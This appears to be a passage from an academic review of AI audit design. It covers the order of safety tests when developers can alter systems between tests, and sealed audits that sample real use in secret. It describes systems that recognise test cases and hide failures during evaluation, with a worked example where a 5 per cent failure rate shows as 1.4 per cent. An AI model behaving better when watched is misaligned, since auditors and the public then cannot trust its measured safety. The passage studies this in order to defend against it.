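The discussion so far assumes that every auditor tests the same system, but in practice a developer can change it before each test. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, ask what order of testing is best when applicants do this. Their applicant must pass two tests, and the organiser's first priority is to admit no unqualified applicants. They consider *manipulation*, which only makes the applicant look better during the test, and *investment*, which really improves it.

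Suppose one auditor checks that a system refuses dangerous requests, and another checks that it answers harmless medical questions. If they test in turn, the developer can submit a very cautious version to one and a more open version to the other. If they test together, a single version must satisfy both. Qiu and Shan give the example of a bank that acquires liquid assets before a liquidity test and gets rid of them before a leverage test.

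If developers invest in improving their systems, the best arrangement is to run both tests at once and set the passing mark at the true standard. A developer can then pass only by building a system that meets both requirements. Running the tests in a random order can work equally well under mild conditions, because a developer that doesn't know which test comes first has a reason to prepare for both.

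If developers make their systems look safer than they are, Qiu and Shan recommend strict tests in a fixed order. The bar must be higher than the true standard, or unqualified applicants will fake their way over it. But a higher bar also excludes some qualified applicants unless they exaggerate a little too. Taking the tests one at a time makes this easier, so more of them pass, while the strict bar still keeps out the unqualified. The drawback is that some developers with safe systems would have to exaggerate their safety to pass.

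The choice of order therefore depends on how developers pass, which an auditor may be unable to tell. A model that behaves better after further training may be safer, or it may have learned to recognise the test. Qiu and Shan also assume that both tests are compulsory and never give a wrong result. Their findings apply to the order of tests within a fixed panel, not to a developer that needs one approval and can choose where to get it.

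### Sealed audits

If a system can recognise tests, auditors can examine its real use instead. Suppose a system fails in 5 per cent of real uses, but recognises 80 per cent of an auditor's test cases and avoids nine in ten of its usual failures in those cases. The auditor would then see a failure rate of 1.4 per cent. A unanimity rule wouldn't help if all the auditors used similar tests.

In the *sealed audit* that deVadoss proposes, the auditor randomly picks in advance which future uses it will examine. It publishes a coded version of the list that nobody can read yet and that the auditor can't change later. The system then runs as normal, with no sign of which uses were picked. Afterwards, reviewers judge those uses, and the auditor reveals the list so that anyone can check it against the coded version. On average, the measured failure rate now matches the true rate of 5 per cent.

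The same sample can be used to grade the auditor. If the auditor certified a failure rate of 1.4 per cent and the rate in the sealed sample is about 5 per cent, its accreditor has a reason to look more closely. This makes a false certificate more likely to be exposed, and in Bolton and colleagues' model the risk of exposure deters catering.

A developer can also make its system look better by declaring a narrow or favourable range of uses, as software vendors can in their Security Targets. deVadoss would compare the declared uses with the real ones and charge a penalty for the difference. No affordable penalty produces complete honesty, because the gain from a very small misstatement always exceeds the penalty for it. But a larger penalty lowers the limit on how much extra failure the developer can hide, and quadrupling the penalty halves that limit.

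A sealed audit requires reviewers who are independent of the developer and whom the system can't detect. The system must also already be in use, so a sealed audit can't be used to decide whether to allow a first release, though it could help to decide whether a limited release should become a full one. Sealed audits work best for common failures. If a system causes a disaster once in a million uses, a sample of 10,000 uses has only about a 1 per cent chance of including one. deVadoss tested these ideas only on artificial data.
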